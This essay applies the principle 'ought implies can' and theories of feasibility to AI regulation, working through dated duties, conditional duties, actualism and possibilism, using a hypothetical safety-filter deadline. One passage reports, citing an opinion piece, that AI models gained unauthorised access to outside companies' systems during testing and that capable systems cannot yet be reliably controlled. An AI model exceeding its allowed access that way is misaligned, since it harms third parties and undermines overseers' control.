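# "Ought implies can" and changing AI capability: should duties follow what is feasible now or what is expected?

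## What "ought implies can" says, and why changing capability makes it hard to apply

"Ought implies can" is the principle in moral philosophy that an agent has a duty to do something only if the agent can do it. In arguments, people more often use the logically equivalent contrapositive, that an agent who cannot do something has no duty to do it. For example, someone who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though they may well have a duty to shout for help.

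The principle is fairly easy to apply when abilities stay the same, but what AI systems can do changes from year to year, and so does what their developers can do to make them safe. Legislators, regulators and companies still have to write duties that will apply for years. They can base those duties on what is feasible at the time of writing or on what they expect to be feasible later, and either choice can go wrong.

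Most writers credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, who held in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that any action to which "ought" applies must be possible under natural conditions. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, trace it further back, to Aristotle and to the Roman law maxim *impossibilium nulla obligatio est* ("there is no obligation to do the impossible"). Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, accepts the attribution to Kant but thinks it is misleading, and points out that people who invoke the principle today typically infer from an inability that there is no duty.

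Kant usually reasoned in the other direction, from duty to ability. Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, collected the main passages, in which Kant argues that we must be capable of becoming better people because the moral law commands it. Kahn, in *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, objects that Kant also reasoned from inability to the absence of a duty. Kant wrote, for instance, that a duty to love is absurd because nobody can love at will. Kahn is right about the logic, since anyone who thinks "ought" entails "can" has to accept the contrapositive. But the direction of the argument still matters in practice. A company may argue that it has no duty to build a certain safeguard because nobody knows how, while a legislator may argue that the company must protect the public, so it had better find a way. Both rely on the same principle, but neither can use it to establish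 whether the safeguard is possible.

Nor does the principle work in reverse. That a developer can do something does not show that it ought to.

### Ability and opportunity

Much of the difficulty lies in the word "can". *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defends a precise version of the principle, in which an agent who has a duty at a given time has both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it at that time. Ability means having the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, while opportunity means being in a situation that allows the agent to use them. A strong chess player whom nobody will play has the ability to win a game but lacks the opportunity. Similarly, an outside tester may know how to check an AI model for dangerous behaviour but have no opportunity to do it because the developer refuses access.

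Vranas requires quite little for someone to be able to do something. A chess player can be able to beat an opponent who usually wins without knowing that she is able to, although she does have to know how to play. Reluctance doesn't make someone unable to act. A person who cannot bear to reach into a cesspool for a lost wallet is still able to do it, and Vranas says the same even of an act that would kill the agent. By that standard, a company is able to adopt a safeguard that would bankrupt it. The expense may be a good reason to say that the company has no duty to adopt the safeguard, but that reason is different from impossibility.

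Other readings of "can" are stricter. Van Berkel and Lyon, who are logicians, distinguish ten versions of the principle. The weakest asks only that an agent's duties do not contradict one another. A somewhat stronger version asks that the required outcome be possible at the moment, which rules out opening a window while tied to a chair. Then comes ability:

⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ

Here ⊗ᵢφ means that φ ought to be the case for agent *i*, [i]φ means that *i* sees to it that φ, and ◇ means that what follows it is possible now. In words, an agent has a duty to bring something about only if a choice the agent has now would guarantee it. To include opportunity, van Berkel and Lyon also require that φ could fail to happen, so nobody has a duty to bring about the inevitable.

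A "guarantee" is a far stricter requirement than anything in Vranas's definition. The difference matters for AI safety because a developer can usually lower the chance that a model causes harm but cannot bring it to zero. If "can" requires a guarantee, the developer has no duty to make the model safe, only duties to take particular steps it can be sure of completing. Under Vranas's definition, the developer could still have a duty to make the model safe even if success were unlikely.

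Philosophers also distinguish *pro tanto* duties from all-things-considered duties. A pro tanto duty counts in favour of an act without settling whether to do it. A developer that finds a security flaw common to many models has a pro tanto duty to warn other developers, and another to keep the details from attackers. Its all-things-considered duty is what it ought to do once it has weighed everything. Vranas applies "ought implies can" to pro tanto duties, so on this view a developer that cannot warn the others does not have even a pro tanto duty to warn them.

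The argument for this has three steps. A duty to do something gives the agent a reason to do it. A reason for action is always a reason for some potential action of that agent. An agent's potential actions are just what the agent can do. Vranas admits that the second step may be more controversial than the principle itself. Someone could reply that if a flawed model might harm people, its developer has a reason to repair it whether or not a repair exists, and that this reason affects what the developer does next, such as how hard it looks for a repair.

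### Three senses of "ought"

Like "can", "ought" changes meaning with context. Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, gives the example of Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his marriage, his job and his health insurance, and now has kidney disease. Larry ought to win the lottery, in the sense that it would be just if he did. But if he asks a friend what he ought to do, "win the lottery" is no answer, because he is asking which action to choose. Schroeder argues that "ought" in this deliberative sense matters directly for advice, settles what to do, makes the person accountable for not doing it, and implies that the person is able to do it, whereas winning the lottery is not in Larry's power.

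In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley (2024) adds a sense concerned with praise and blame and asks where the principle holds. The test case, from Vranas, is a student who promised a paper by 9 am but went to the movies the night before and has written nothing by 8:57.

- As a statement of what would be ideal, "you ought to hand in the paper by nine" is true. The ideal does not shrink to fit the student, so here "ought" does not imply "can".
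- As guidance on what to do in the next three minutes, the same sentence is useless. The student cannot follow it, and in this deliberative sense has no such duty. Here "ought" does imply "can".
- As a way of assigning blame, the sentence still has force, because the student caused the inability. Had the student spent the past month in a coma, it would have none. In this sense "ought" implies "can" unless the agent is to blame for being unable.

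Bradley argues for this scheme on the ground that it explains why people's intuitions conflict. Defenders of the principle cite a swimmer, Aurelia, who cannot reach a drowning man because sharks would attack her. She clearly seems to have no duty to rescue him, which is the intuition we should expect, since readers of the story are thinking about what she could do and whether anyone should blame her. Yet Aurelia could also truthfully say that she ought to save him and cannot. She would then be describing the best outcome, which is out of reach. Bradley derives the exception for blame, which might otherwise look ad hoc, from the more general idea that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do. The student could foresee that an evening at the movies would leave no paper to hand in.

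The philosopher James Griffin objected to ideals that nobody can meet, holding that a norm that ignores human limits is "no norm at all". Stern replies that judging an agent differs from judging an act. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not help, but it does not follow that what they did was right. This seems correct, and it gives an independent reason to separate the ideal sense of "ought" from the sense that concerns blame. It also means that the ideal is of rather little use to someone who needs instructions.

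A more awkward objection is that Bradley's scheme makes real disputes disappear. If the professor means one thing by "ought" and the student another, they have nothing to disagree about. One of Bradley's answers is that they disagree about which sense the conversation should use, and that this matters when a punishment depends on it. Arguments about AI often look like this. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and no known method reliably stops it from doing so when a determined user asks. A critic who says that the model ought to refuse every such request is correctly describing the ideal, and a developer who answers that nobody can achieve this may also be right. But this leaves open what the developer ought to do instead, and its options usually include keeping the model off the market. It also leaves open whether the developer is to blame, since it may lack a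 method because it cut its own safety research the year before.

Legal rules are harder to classify. Bradley thinks it is natural to read moral and legal codes as statements of the ideal, which is why a kleptomaniac ought not to steal even if unable to stop. But a statute that requires companies to act by a certain date, and fines those that fail, is also used to guide conduct and assign blame. To that extent, legislators have to consider what companies can do.

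### The two abilities that change

AI progress includes improvements in what AI systems can do, whether helpful or dangerous, and in what developers can do to make those systems safe. These two kinds of improvement affect duties in different ways.

When AI gains a helpful ability, the law can expect more of people who could use it. Many professional duties depend on what is "reasonably practicable" or on what a competent practitioner would do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), such standards shift toward expecting people to use an AI tool once it outperforms them at a reasonable cost, though a human still holds the duty. The paper cites enforcement against the Australian companies Westpac and Crown, where the lack of adequate automated monitoring was itself the breach.

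Dangerous abilities make safeguards more urgent without making them easier to build. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece that argues for slowing AI development, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May. It also says that no one knows how to keep the most capable systems reliably under human control. If that is right, AI systems can already do damage that no one can yet reliably prevent.

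"Ought implies can" constrains duties only through the ability to act on a danger. A danger can be severe without anyone being able to remove it. The need for a duty and the ability to fulfil it can therefore diverge, and a rule-maker who considers only one will misjudge what to require.

### Who bears the duty

It also matters whose ability is in question. "The model ought not to help with break-ins" sounds like a duty of the model, while "the developer ought to prevent the model from helping with break-ins" is a duty of the developer. The law has so far imposed duties of the second kind. *Law-Following AI* notes that modern legal systems always direct their commands at human beings, and protect even animals by imposing duties on people. AI agents, meaning systems that can browse the internet, deal with other parties and write software on a user's behalf, challenge the assumption that the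 law need only address people.

For now, it is more practical to place the duty on the developer than on the model. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that society already relies heavily on the leading developers to discover, understand and reduce the risks of their own models. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes holding developers to the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", a prudent expert guided by emerging industry standards. The standard would rise as the industry learns. There is also little basis for blaming the model itself, since *No One to Blame* (2026) describes AI systems as having no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions.

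Developers publish statements about how their models should behave. Beer (2026), in *What ought AI do?*, points out that when OpenAI speaks of ideal model behaviour, it presupposes some view of what AI ought to do. Whether an AI system can bear duties at all is contested, but such statements make sense either way, because they can be read as design requirements on the developer. "The model should be honest" then means roughly that the developer should build an honest model.

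That translation works up to a point. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, considers the view that norms about artefacts are norms about designers. This view fits a new car that explodes when the driver turns the key, because the designer should have done better, but it does not fit a car that fails to start because it is old. The old car still ought to start, in the sense that a car that does not start is a poor one. Yet the manufacturer has done what it had to do within the state of the art, since no designer has ever built a car that never wears out.

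A model that sometimes states falsehoods may be like the old car. If no developer can yet eliminate such errors, "the model should never state a falsehood" is still a sound standard for judging the model, but its developer could not follow it as an order. The model's abilities and the developer's can also change separately. A finished model may be unable to meet a standard that its developer could build the next model to meet, so the model's failure today does not excuse the developer from trying.

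### Two ways to get a duty wrong

Suppose a regulator writes a rule on how securely developers must isolate their models during testing. At the time, no model can break into an outside company's systems, so the rule requires only light precautions. This duty is tied to present ability, because its content depends on what can be done when the regulator writes it. Then models learn to break in, and the rule becomes too lax. Developers who follow it are now running tests that endanger other companies, and the rule still doesn't require stronger isolation, which they could easily afford.

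Suppose a legislature sees forecasts of rapid research progress and requires every developer to prove by 2029 that its models have no hidden aims. This duty is tied to expected ability. If the research stalls, nobody will have a way to prove this by the deadline. Developers could then comply only by withdrawing their models, which the legislature may never have intended. If officials are unwilling to enforce the requirement, the deadline will pass without effect, and developers will have some reason to doubt the next one.

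## The date at which the ability must exist

Laws and company policies often create duties that fall due later. A legislature that acts in 2027 may give companies until 2029 to comply, and what those companies can do will change in between. To apply "ought implies can" to such a duty, we need one date for the duty and another for the act:

*If at time t an agent ought to do X at a later time u, then at t some course of action open to the agent leads to doing X at u.*

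In symbols:

Oₜ(Xᵤ) → Cₜ(Xᵤ)

Here OₜXᵤ means that at time *t* the agent ought to bring about its doing X at time *u*, and CₜXᵤ means that at *t* the agent can bring this about. The duty and the ability both exist at *t*, but the act comes later. A shipyard that signs a contract in March to deliver a ship in December can therefore have that duty in March, when it has no ship, as long as it can still build one in time.

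Vranas includes these dates in his 2007 version of the principle. Suppose someone has an evening appointment and misses the noon flight needed to get there. They could keep the appointment in the morning but not in the afternoon. The later inability does not cancel the duty they had in the morning, but by the afternoon they no longer have it.

Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, argues that a person can have the ability today to do something next year, because even the ability to scratch your nose "now" is an ability to do something in the very near future, since scratching takes a moment. But people do not already have the ability to do everything they will later be able to do. A worker who gets paid tomorrow has the ability today to pay bills tomorrow, but someone who will win the lottery tomorrow, with no reason to expect it, does not have the ability today to give ten million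 dollars to charity tomorrow. Vranas explains the difference by what it is reasonable to expect today.

So what an agent can do now depends partly on expectations about the future. A developer whose engineers understand a safeguard but need a year to finish it is like the worker waiting for payday, while one that needs a breakthrough nobody has reason to expect is like the lottery winner, even if the breakthrough arrives.

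### When a duty ends

Vranas argues for "ought implies can" by linking duties to reasons and reasons to abilities, and every step concerns the same agent at the same time. A duty therefore ends as soon as the agent becomes unable to fulfil it, even if the deadline is still some time away.

Critics have offered counterexamples. A man has promised to marry a woman in Boston at 9 am, but at 8:30 he boards a plane to Seattle. A debtor has to repay a bank by 9 am, but at 8:50 a thief takes the money. The critics say both still have these duties at 8:57. Vranas holds that the duties ended at 8:30 and 8:50 and were replaced by new ones that the man and the debtor can fulfil. The man has to apologise, and the debtor has to repay the loan as soon as possible, perhaps with interest.

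The critics also have to admit that the original duty ends at some point, since at 9:01 nobody can have a duty to get married at 9:00. The two sides disagree only about whether it ends when the inability begins or when the deadline passes, so the defenders' answer is less of a trick to save the principle than it may look.

One of Vranas's two arguments for the earlier time concerns a rare book that you borrowed from a friend and promised to return by 9 am today. Yesterday you lost it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which your friend would like almost as much. You clearly have a duty to buy it and hand it over by 9. If the original duty were still in force, you would have a duty to hand over both copies, and you evidently don't. A critic could answer that the duty to buy the second copy exists only because you are about to break your promise about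 the first, so the two duties don't combine into a duty to hand over both. Vranas claims only that such cases shift the burden of proof to the critics, which seems about right.

The other argument concerns what changes at the deadline. At 8:59 it is still logically possible for the student who went to the movies to finish the paper on time by typing at superhuman speed. At 9:01 finishing on time is not even logically possible. It would be strange if the student's duty depended on such a remote possibility.

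It seems natural to blame the man for not being in Boston at nine, even if his duty to be there has ended by then. Vranas's explanation, which resembles Bradley's, is that the absence is a bad consequence of boarding the plane, which the man had a duty not to do. Even if the woman called off the wedding just after take-off, he would still be to blame for boarding. The debtor's interest payments have a similar explanation. New duties can arise without anyone having broken an old one, as when a bank grants an extension in return for a fee.

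A more serious worry is that people could escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them. Vranas replies that everyone must accept that this sometimes happens, since the student could escape the duty to write the paper by killing the professor. The important question is whether the agent avoids the consequences, and the idle student still deserves to fail the course.

Vranas also discusses a legal case in which a driver could not slow down because the car's cruise control had stuck. The court looked back to the last point at which the driver had a choice, and held the driver liable for switching the cruise control on rather than for failing to switch it off.

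A duty that ends because someone loses the ability to fulfil it can also return if the ability does. In Vranas's 2018 article, a guest in Detroit has promised to attend a wedding in Boston at 4 pm. At noon the guest misses the last flight before a snowstorm closes the airport, so the duty ends. If someone offers the guest a seat on a military plane at 1 pm, the duty returns, because the promise is still in force. Similarly, if companies lose the ability to comply with a statute and a new technique restores that ability, their duty could resume without new legislation.

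### Duties with a condition

Many duties in AI policy apply only if a developer does something, such as releasing a model. The principle as stated so far covers unconditional duties, but Vranas extended it to conditional ones in 2018. In his example, you have a duty to vaccinate someone tomorrow if you synthesise a vaccine today. If you cannot synthesise a vaccine, you cannot vaccinate anyone, but you can still avoid violating the duty, because you would violate it only by making the vaccine and then failing to vaccinate.

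Vranas says that an agent *satisfies* this duty by making the vaccine and giving it, and *avoids* it by not making the vaccine. Either way, the agent *obeys* it. Under the revised principle, an agent has a duty only at times when the agent can obey it. Requiring the ability to satisfy the duty would be too strict. Someone who has promised to shelter in the basement if a tornado hits the town has that conditional duty, even though they cannot make a tornado hit. They can obey it by going down to the basement.

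Vranas adds that it must also be possible to violate a duty. Suppose you have promised a friend that their terminally ill dog will be dead by midnight, and at noon you give it a fatal poison with no antidote. You could still shoot the dog, but you no longer need to do anything, so the duty has ended. Vranas concludes from the two requirements that obeying a duty must be a "live option", meaning that the agent can bring it about and that it is not going to happen anyway. In the vaccine case, you therefore have the duty only if something you could do today might produce a vaccine, because otherwise you could not violate it.

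When an agent loses an ability, the effect on a conditional duty depends on who controls the condition. Compare two runners who both become paralysed at noon on the day before a marathon.

- One has promised to run unless it snows tonight. This runner's duty ends at noon, because nobody can make it snow.
- The other has promised to run unless they withdraw today. This runner can still withdraw, so the duty survives, and withdrawing is now the only way to obey it. If the runner recovers at 3 pm, running becomes an option again and there is no longer any need to withdraw.

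A developer that decides for itself whether to release a model is in the position of the runner who can withdraw.

### Ten versions in a logic of choice

The table lists Van Berkel and Lyon's ten versions of the principle, which they state in STIT ("seeing to it that") logic. As before, ⊗ᵢ marks what ought to be the case for agent *i*, [i] what *i* guarantees by choosing, and ◇ what is possible now. The letter φ stands for a state of affairs, such as a filter meeting a legal limit, and ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "implies".

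| "Ought" implies | Formula | In words: if φ ought to be the case for *i*, then |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ⊗ᵢφ → ¬⊗ᵢ¬φ | it is not also true that φ ought not to be the case for *i* |
| Actual possibility | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇φ | φ can come true now |
| Ability | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ | *i* has a choice that guarantees φ |
| Violability | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇¬φ | φ can fail to come true |
| Refrainability | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ | *i* can choose not to guarantee φ |
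| Opportunity | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | φ can come true and can fail to |
| Ability and opportunity | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | *i* can guarantee φ, and φ is not inevitable |
| Control | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) | *i* can guarantee φ and can guarantee its opposite |
| Normative possibility | ⊗ᵢφ → ⊗ᵢ◇φ | it ought to be possible that φ |
| Normative ability | ⊗ᵢφ → ⊗ᵢ◇[i]φ | it ought to be possible for *i* to guarantee φ |

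Van Berkel and Lyon then work out which versions imply which others. The ability version implies both actual and logical possibility. Normative ability is independent of all three, so someone could hold that an agent ought to be able to fulfil its duties without holding that it always can. To prove the versions that involve violation or control, they include the possibility of violation in the definition of a duty, which they concede may look ad hoc.

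The formulas contain no dates and describe only the choices available at a single moment. If we add dates to the ability version, it requires that a choice made at *t* guarantee φ at *u*. A choice that a developer makes in 2027 can hardly guarantee anything about 2029, because the developer will make many more choices in between. The version with two dates therefore refers to a course of action, which may consist of many choices over time.

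### A filter with a deadline

Imagine a developer whose model has a filter that should block dangerous requests. The filter misses 20 in every 1,000. In January 2027 a legislature passes a rule that the filter may miss no more than 1 in 1,000 from January 2029. The developer knows how to build a filter that good, and the work takes 18 months. (For simplicity, assume that the work would certainly succeed.)

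In January 2027 the developer cannot meet the limit with its current filter. But it can finish the work by the deadline if it starts by July 2027, so it already has the duty to meet the limit in January 2029. It can wait until July to start, since a project that began in January 2027 would be ready in July 2028, six months early. Meanwhile it must not do anything that would put the limit out of reach, such as dismissing the only engineers who can do the work.

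A legislator who looked only at what the filter could do in January 2027 would have rejected the rule as impossible, but looking only at January 2029 would have meant overlooking that the last chance to comply comes 18 months earlier, in July 2027. The duty also depends on how long the work takes. If a second developer needs 30 months, it cannot finish before July 2029, so it never has a duty to meet the limit by January 2029.

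Suppose the first developer starts in October 2027 instead of July, and so finishes in April 2029, three months late. On Vranas's view, its duty to meet the January deadline ended in July 2027, although nobody will see a breach of the rule for another 18 months. The developer instead has duties it can fulfil, such as finishing as soon as possible and reducing the harm in the meantime. Whether it is to blame for starting late is a separate question. If the filter receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month and does not improve until the work is complete, it will miss 600 of them between January and April 2029, although the rule allows only 30. These figures roughly indicate how much harm the developer must now prevent by other means.

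The original duty might still come back. If someone publishes a method in March 2028 that would let the developer finish in nine months, the developer can be ready by December and has the duty again, like the wedding guest with a seat on the military plane.

In January 2029, if no such method has appeared, the filter still misses 20 in 1,000, and nothing the developer does that day will improve it. The limit of 1 in 1,000 remains the standard for judging the filter, even though the developer can no longer meet it. Vranas (2024) describes a similar case in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, where an accountant is responsible for a tax return due at 5 pm and the company's computer network crashes at 4:55. According to Vranas, the accountant no longer has a duty to see that the return goes in on time, and neither does anyone else, but it may still be true that the return ought to be in by five. He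 compares this to a fire code that requires every building to have an emergency exit without assigning anyone the job of providing it.

Whether the missed start ends the developer's duty depends on the rule's wording. Suppose the rule said instead that *if* a developer offers a model to the public after January 2029, the filter must meet the limit. The developer could still obey this in January by withdrawing the model until April. Like the paralysed runner who can withdraw from the race, it would still have its duty.

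### Predictable failure

The cases so far have concerned whether the developer can finish the work. But a developer may be able to finish and still be certain not to, because it always moves its engineers to more profitable projects. Does that certainty affect what it ought to do now?

Philosophers usually discuss this question through the case of Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a variant in 1986. A student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but never reviews it, the student will get no job.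 The professor is able to review the paper but, having agreed, would not get round to it.

*Possibilists* hold that the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts the professor can perform. *Actualists* hold that the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines both views with one date for when the agent has the duty and another for the act, and both definitions require that the agent can perform the act. The two sides can therefore agree about "ought implies can" while disagreeing about whether to compare an agent's options by what the agent *could* do next or by what the agent *would* do next.

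PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* explains that an agent "could" do something later, in the sense used here, if some available schedule of intentions, starting now, would lead to it. The professor could review the paper in this sense, because there are intentions that would get it done, but the professor won't keep them.

The filter case can take the same form. In July 2027 the developer can build its own filter, which would miss 1 in 1,000, or buy an existing one that misses 4 in 1,000, but it cannot afford both. If it starts building, it will abandon the project in 2028 and still miss 20 in 1,000 at the deadline. A possibilist would say it ought to build, while an actualist would say it ought to buy.

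The usual objection to actualism is that it excuses agents because of their own vices. Suppose two developers have the same money and engineers, but only one of them reliably finishes what it starts. According to the actualist, the reliable developer ought to build the better filter, but the unreliable one has no duty to, because it is unreliable. It could even cite its record of broken commitments as a reason for making a weaker commitment. Actualists can reply that the unreliable developer is still open to criticism for its character, and that ignoring its character would make things worse for the public. This is a fair point about what to advise, but it does not explain why a bad record should reduce what the developer owes.

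Actualism also has an awkward logical consequence. Normally, someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. But under actualism, the professor ought to agree and review, since this is the best choice when taken as a single option, and yet ought not to agree. The debate began with this kind of puzzle. According to Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, it grew out of an argument in deontic logic, the logic of duty, that utilitarianism is incoherent.

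Possibilism has a problem too, because following it halfway can be disastrous. If the professor agrees to review the paper because a better person would agree and then do it, but never does the review, the student is left with no job.

Douglas Portmore's *securitism* is one attempt at a position in between. It considers only what an agent can secure by what it intends now. *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classes it as a new species of actualism. Under securitism, the professor ought to agree to the review if a firm resolution today would lead to its completion, and ought to decline if no present resolution would last until the paper arrives. Similarly, if the developer could resolve in July 2027 to do something that would ensure the project is finished, such as signing a contract with outside engineers that it cannot cancel, it could not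 use its expected loss of interest as an excuse. An agent so unreliable that no present resolution would hold would still have that excuse.

*Hybridists* use two senses of "ought", much as Bradley does. The moral "ought" follows possibilism, and the practical "ought" allows for the agent's failings. Timmerman explains that the practical "ought" may require someone to do something wrong now to prevent themselves from doing something worse later. On this view, it would be morally wrong for the developer to buy the weaker filter, but in the practical sense it should buy it, given that it will not finish its own.

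Hybridism seems the most useful of these views for thinking about companies, because it separates the developer's duty from the advice someone might give it. A regulator does not have to settle the debate. It can plan for the developer to break its commitments, because the developer's future choices are not the regulator's own. It could require the developer to put the project's money in a separate account, or to buy the weaker filter if work has not begun by July 2027. Neither step would concede that the developer's unreliability reduces its duty.

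## What counts as being able

On one account of what "can" means, a developer that always moves its engineers to more profitable work is still able to build the better filter, because it would succeed if it kept at the job. Rival accounts come mostly from political philosophy, where people often reject proposals as infeasible and disagree about what "infeasible" means.

### From possibility to probability

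The most permissive account asks only whether success is possible. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes it like this:

BF(O) if and only if ∃A P(O | A) > 0

An outcome is feasible in the binary, yes-or-no sense (BF) if some agent has an available action that gives that outcome a probability above zero. Read literally, this definition counts too many outcomes as feasible. For example, someone with no medical training could, with extraordinary luck, make exactly the right cuts in open-heart surgery. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, adapts this example from Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood, and denies that the operation would be feasible for her if someone had a heart attack in her house.

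Judging ability by how likely the outcome is would be the opposite mistake. In an example from David Estlund, nothing would get a professor to dance like a chicken in front of the students. The professor is almost certain not to do it, but obviously could.

Brennan and Southwood's solution, in 2007, was to define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". If S is success, T is trying and *r* is whatever probability counts as reasonable, an act is feasible when:

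P(S | T) ≥ r

The dance is feasible because the professor would almost certainly succeed if they tried, while the operation is not, because the amateur surgeon would almost certainly fail. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of trying to move its models to more secure servers, and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. The feasibility of the move is 90%, even though the probability that it happens is only 1.8%.

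The formula concerns what *would* happen if the agent tried, which may not be clear from its past record. A developer that attempts only easy projects may have finished 90% of them, but this is weak evidence of its chances with a hard one.

### Agents who will not try

The formula assumes that the agent tries, so unwillingness does not affect what is feasible. Lawford-Smith thinks this is right, because what people prefer to do does not limit what they are obliged to do. This leaves open what to say about people who cannot bring themselves to try.

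Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, acknowledges that such cases are a problem for the account he helped to invent. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish, and someone is drowning among harmless ones. He would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no chance that he will try. The account implies that the rescue is feasible, which many people find hard to accept.

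Stemplowska proposes a test to separate the unwilling from the unable. An act is feasible if some conceivable incentive would make the agent likely to do it. The incentive can be something nobody could provide, such as immortality. The chicken dancer passes, as do many people with phobias, but someone who has gone long enough without sleep fails, because no reward could keep them awake. Stemplowska makes an exception for moral conviction, since a person may be able to commit murder even if nothing could induce them to do it. *The Concept of Feasibility* objects that people can be just as immovable about things that have nothing to do with morality. For example, someone may be too stubborn to abandon a project whatever the incentive, though they could easily do so if they wanted.

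Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, keeps the simpler view that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. He argues that cases where people seem unable to try hardly matter in politics, because even most people addicted to heroin can find the motivation to stop. Someone frozen with fear during an armed robbery may be unable to try, but political theory rarely concerns such cases.

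Companies are easier to judge than people with phobias. If a company says that it cannot delay a product, we can ask whether it would do so for a large enough payment, and it almost certainly would. The incentive test has a further condition, however, which is that the agent must know how to do the act, and must not learn it from the offer itself. A prisoner who has no idea that pressing a certain stone opens a secret passage is unable to escape that way. A huge prize might therefore reveal that a company could have delayed its product all along, but it would not make the company able today to build a safeguard that nobody knows how to design. (The prize might pay for research that makes the company able later, which raises the separate question of duties to expand one's ability.)

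### Hard and soft constraints

Pablo Gilabert and Lawford-Smith combine a yes-or-no test with a scale. An outcome passes the test if no *hard constraint* rules it out. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints on everyone at all times. Others apply to a particular agent at a particular time. For example, a builder cannot spend beyond the absolute limit of their budget, and someone who speaks only English cannot speak Portuguese today.

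An outcome that passes the test then gets a place on the scale, which depends on *soft constraints*. These are economic, institutional and cultural conditions that make success less likely without ruling it out. Lawford-Smith defines the scalar feasibility (SF) of an outcome as its probability given the best action available:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

The word "best" matters because people can try to do something in many ways. Whether breaking a window is feasible depends on what happens when you throw a brick at it, not when you stare at it.

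The number of chips a developer can get this week is a hard constraint on this week's testing, while its customers' dislike of slow responses is a soft constraint on adding safety checks that take time.

David Wiens argues that the distinction is mistaken because money, technology and political goodwill are all finite and so impose hard limits too. Silva replies that some economic limits can be hard while others are soft. The United States has the resources for a cheaper and fairer health system, as other countries' systems suggest, but is held back by political opposition that people might overcome. This seems right, though it means that calling a constraint "economic" or "technical" doesn't settle whether it is hard or soft.

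### Whether a scale can limit duty

Applying "ought implies can" requires a yes-or-no answer about whether someone can do something, and a feasibility of 0.3 doesn't provide one. *The Concept of Feasibility* points out that a scale can rank proposals but cannot by itself rule any out.

Lawford-Smith largely accepts this. She keeps the binary test to rule out outcomes that have no chance of happening, but thinks it has to be weak, because a stricter test would exclude very good outcomes that people might have achieved. A weak test seldom excludes anything, so choosing between options mostly depends on how feasible each one is, weighed alongside how desirable the outcome is and what the attempt risks. Suppose one safety project has a 10% chance of preventing 1,000 injuries and another has a 90% chance of preventing 50. The first prevents 100 injuries on average and the second 45, so the less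 feasible project may well be the better choice.

Brennan and Southwood instead use the word "reasonable" to set a threshold on the scale. Stemplowska assumes that it is at least 50%, while allowing that the right figure could be higher or lower. Any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but it's more troubling that the right figure seems to depend on what is at stake. A lifeguard with a 20% chance of reaching a drowning child should probably go in, whereas a surgeon with a 20% chance of curing a mild backache should not operate. A threshold that varies with the stakes seems to measure whether an attempt is worth making rather than whether the agent is able to succeed.

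Another option is to change what the duty requires. A developer with a 30% chance of making its model resist every known attack can still certainly hire testers, run the attacks and fix the flaws they find. A rule can either require or not require each of these steps, and rule-makers can use the scale to decide which ones to require. But a developer could then do everything the rule requires and still release a model that fails. Rule-makers may therefore also want to forbid release unless the model resists the attacks.

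### Impossible and too costly

Some philosophers define the feasible as whatever an agent can achieve without undue burden. Southwood objects that this confuses whether an option is feasible with how burdensome it is. If an option is infeasible, there is no point in deliberating about it. But people sometimes have to consider an extremely burdensome option, because the alternatives may be even worse.

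Stemplowska borrows G. A. Cohen's distinction between how difficult an act is and how much the person doing it would mind. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult, but she wouldn't much mind doing it. Kissing a frog is easy but disgusting. She thinks feasibility should depend on difficulty, not disgust. Lawford-Smith similarly denies that great effort makes an act less feasible. A man who stages his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage may need all his time and money, but he can do it. Betting everything on black at a casino takes almost no effort, yet the chance of doubling the money is slightly below half.

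Ordinary speech often blurs the line between impossible and excessive demands. Van Ackeren and Kühler (2015), in *Ethics on Edge?*, discuss a student who misses an appointment with a professor after a truck breaks both his legs. We would say he couldn't come, even if he could have dragged himself there, bleeding, in time. They also note that some philosophers treat "ought implies can" as a principle of fairness. On that reading, an impossible demand is just the extreme case of an excessive one, and the boundary between the two matters less.

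The difference between a safeguard that is too expensive and one that is impossible still matters to anyone who has to respond to the excuse. If a safeguard is too expensive, a government might subsidise it, the price might fall, or the danger might be serious enough to justify the expense. None of these helps if the safeguard is impossible.

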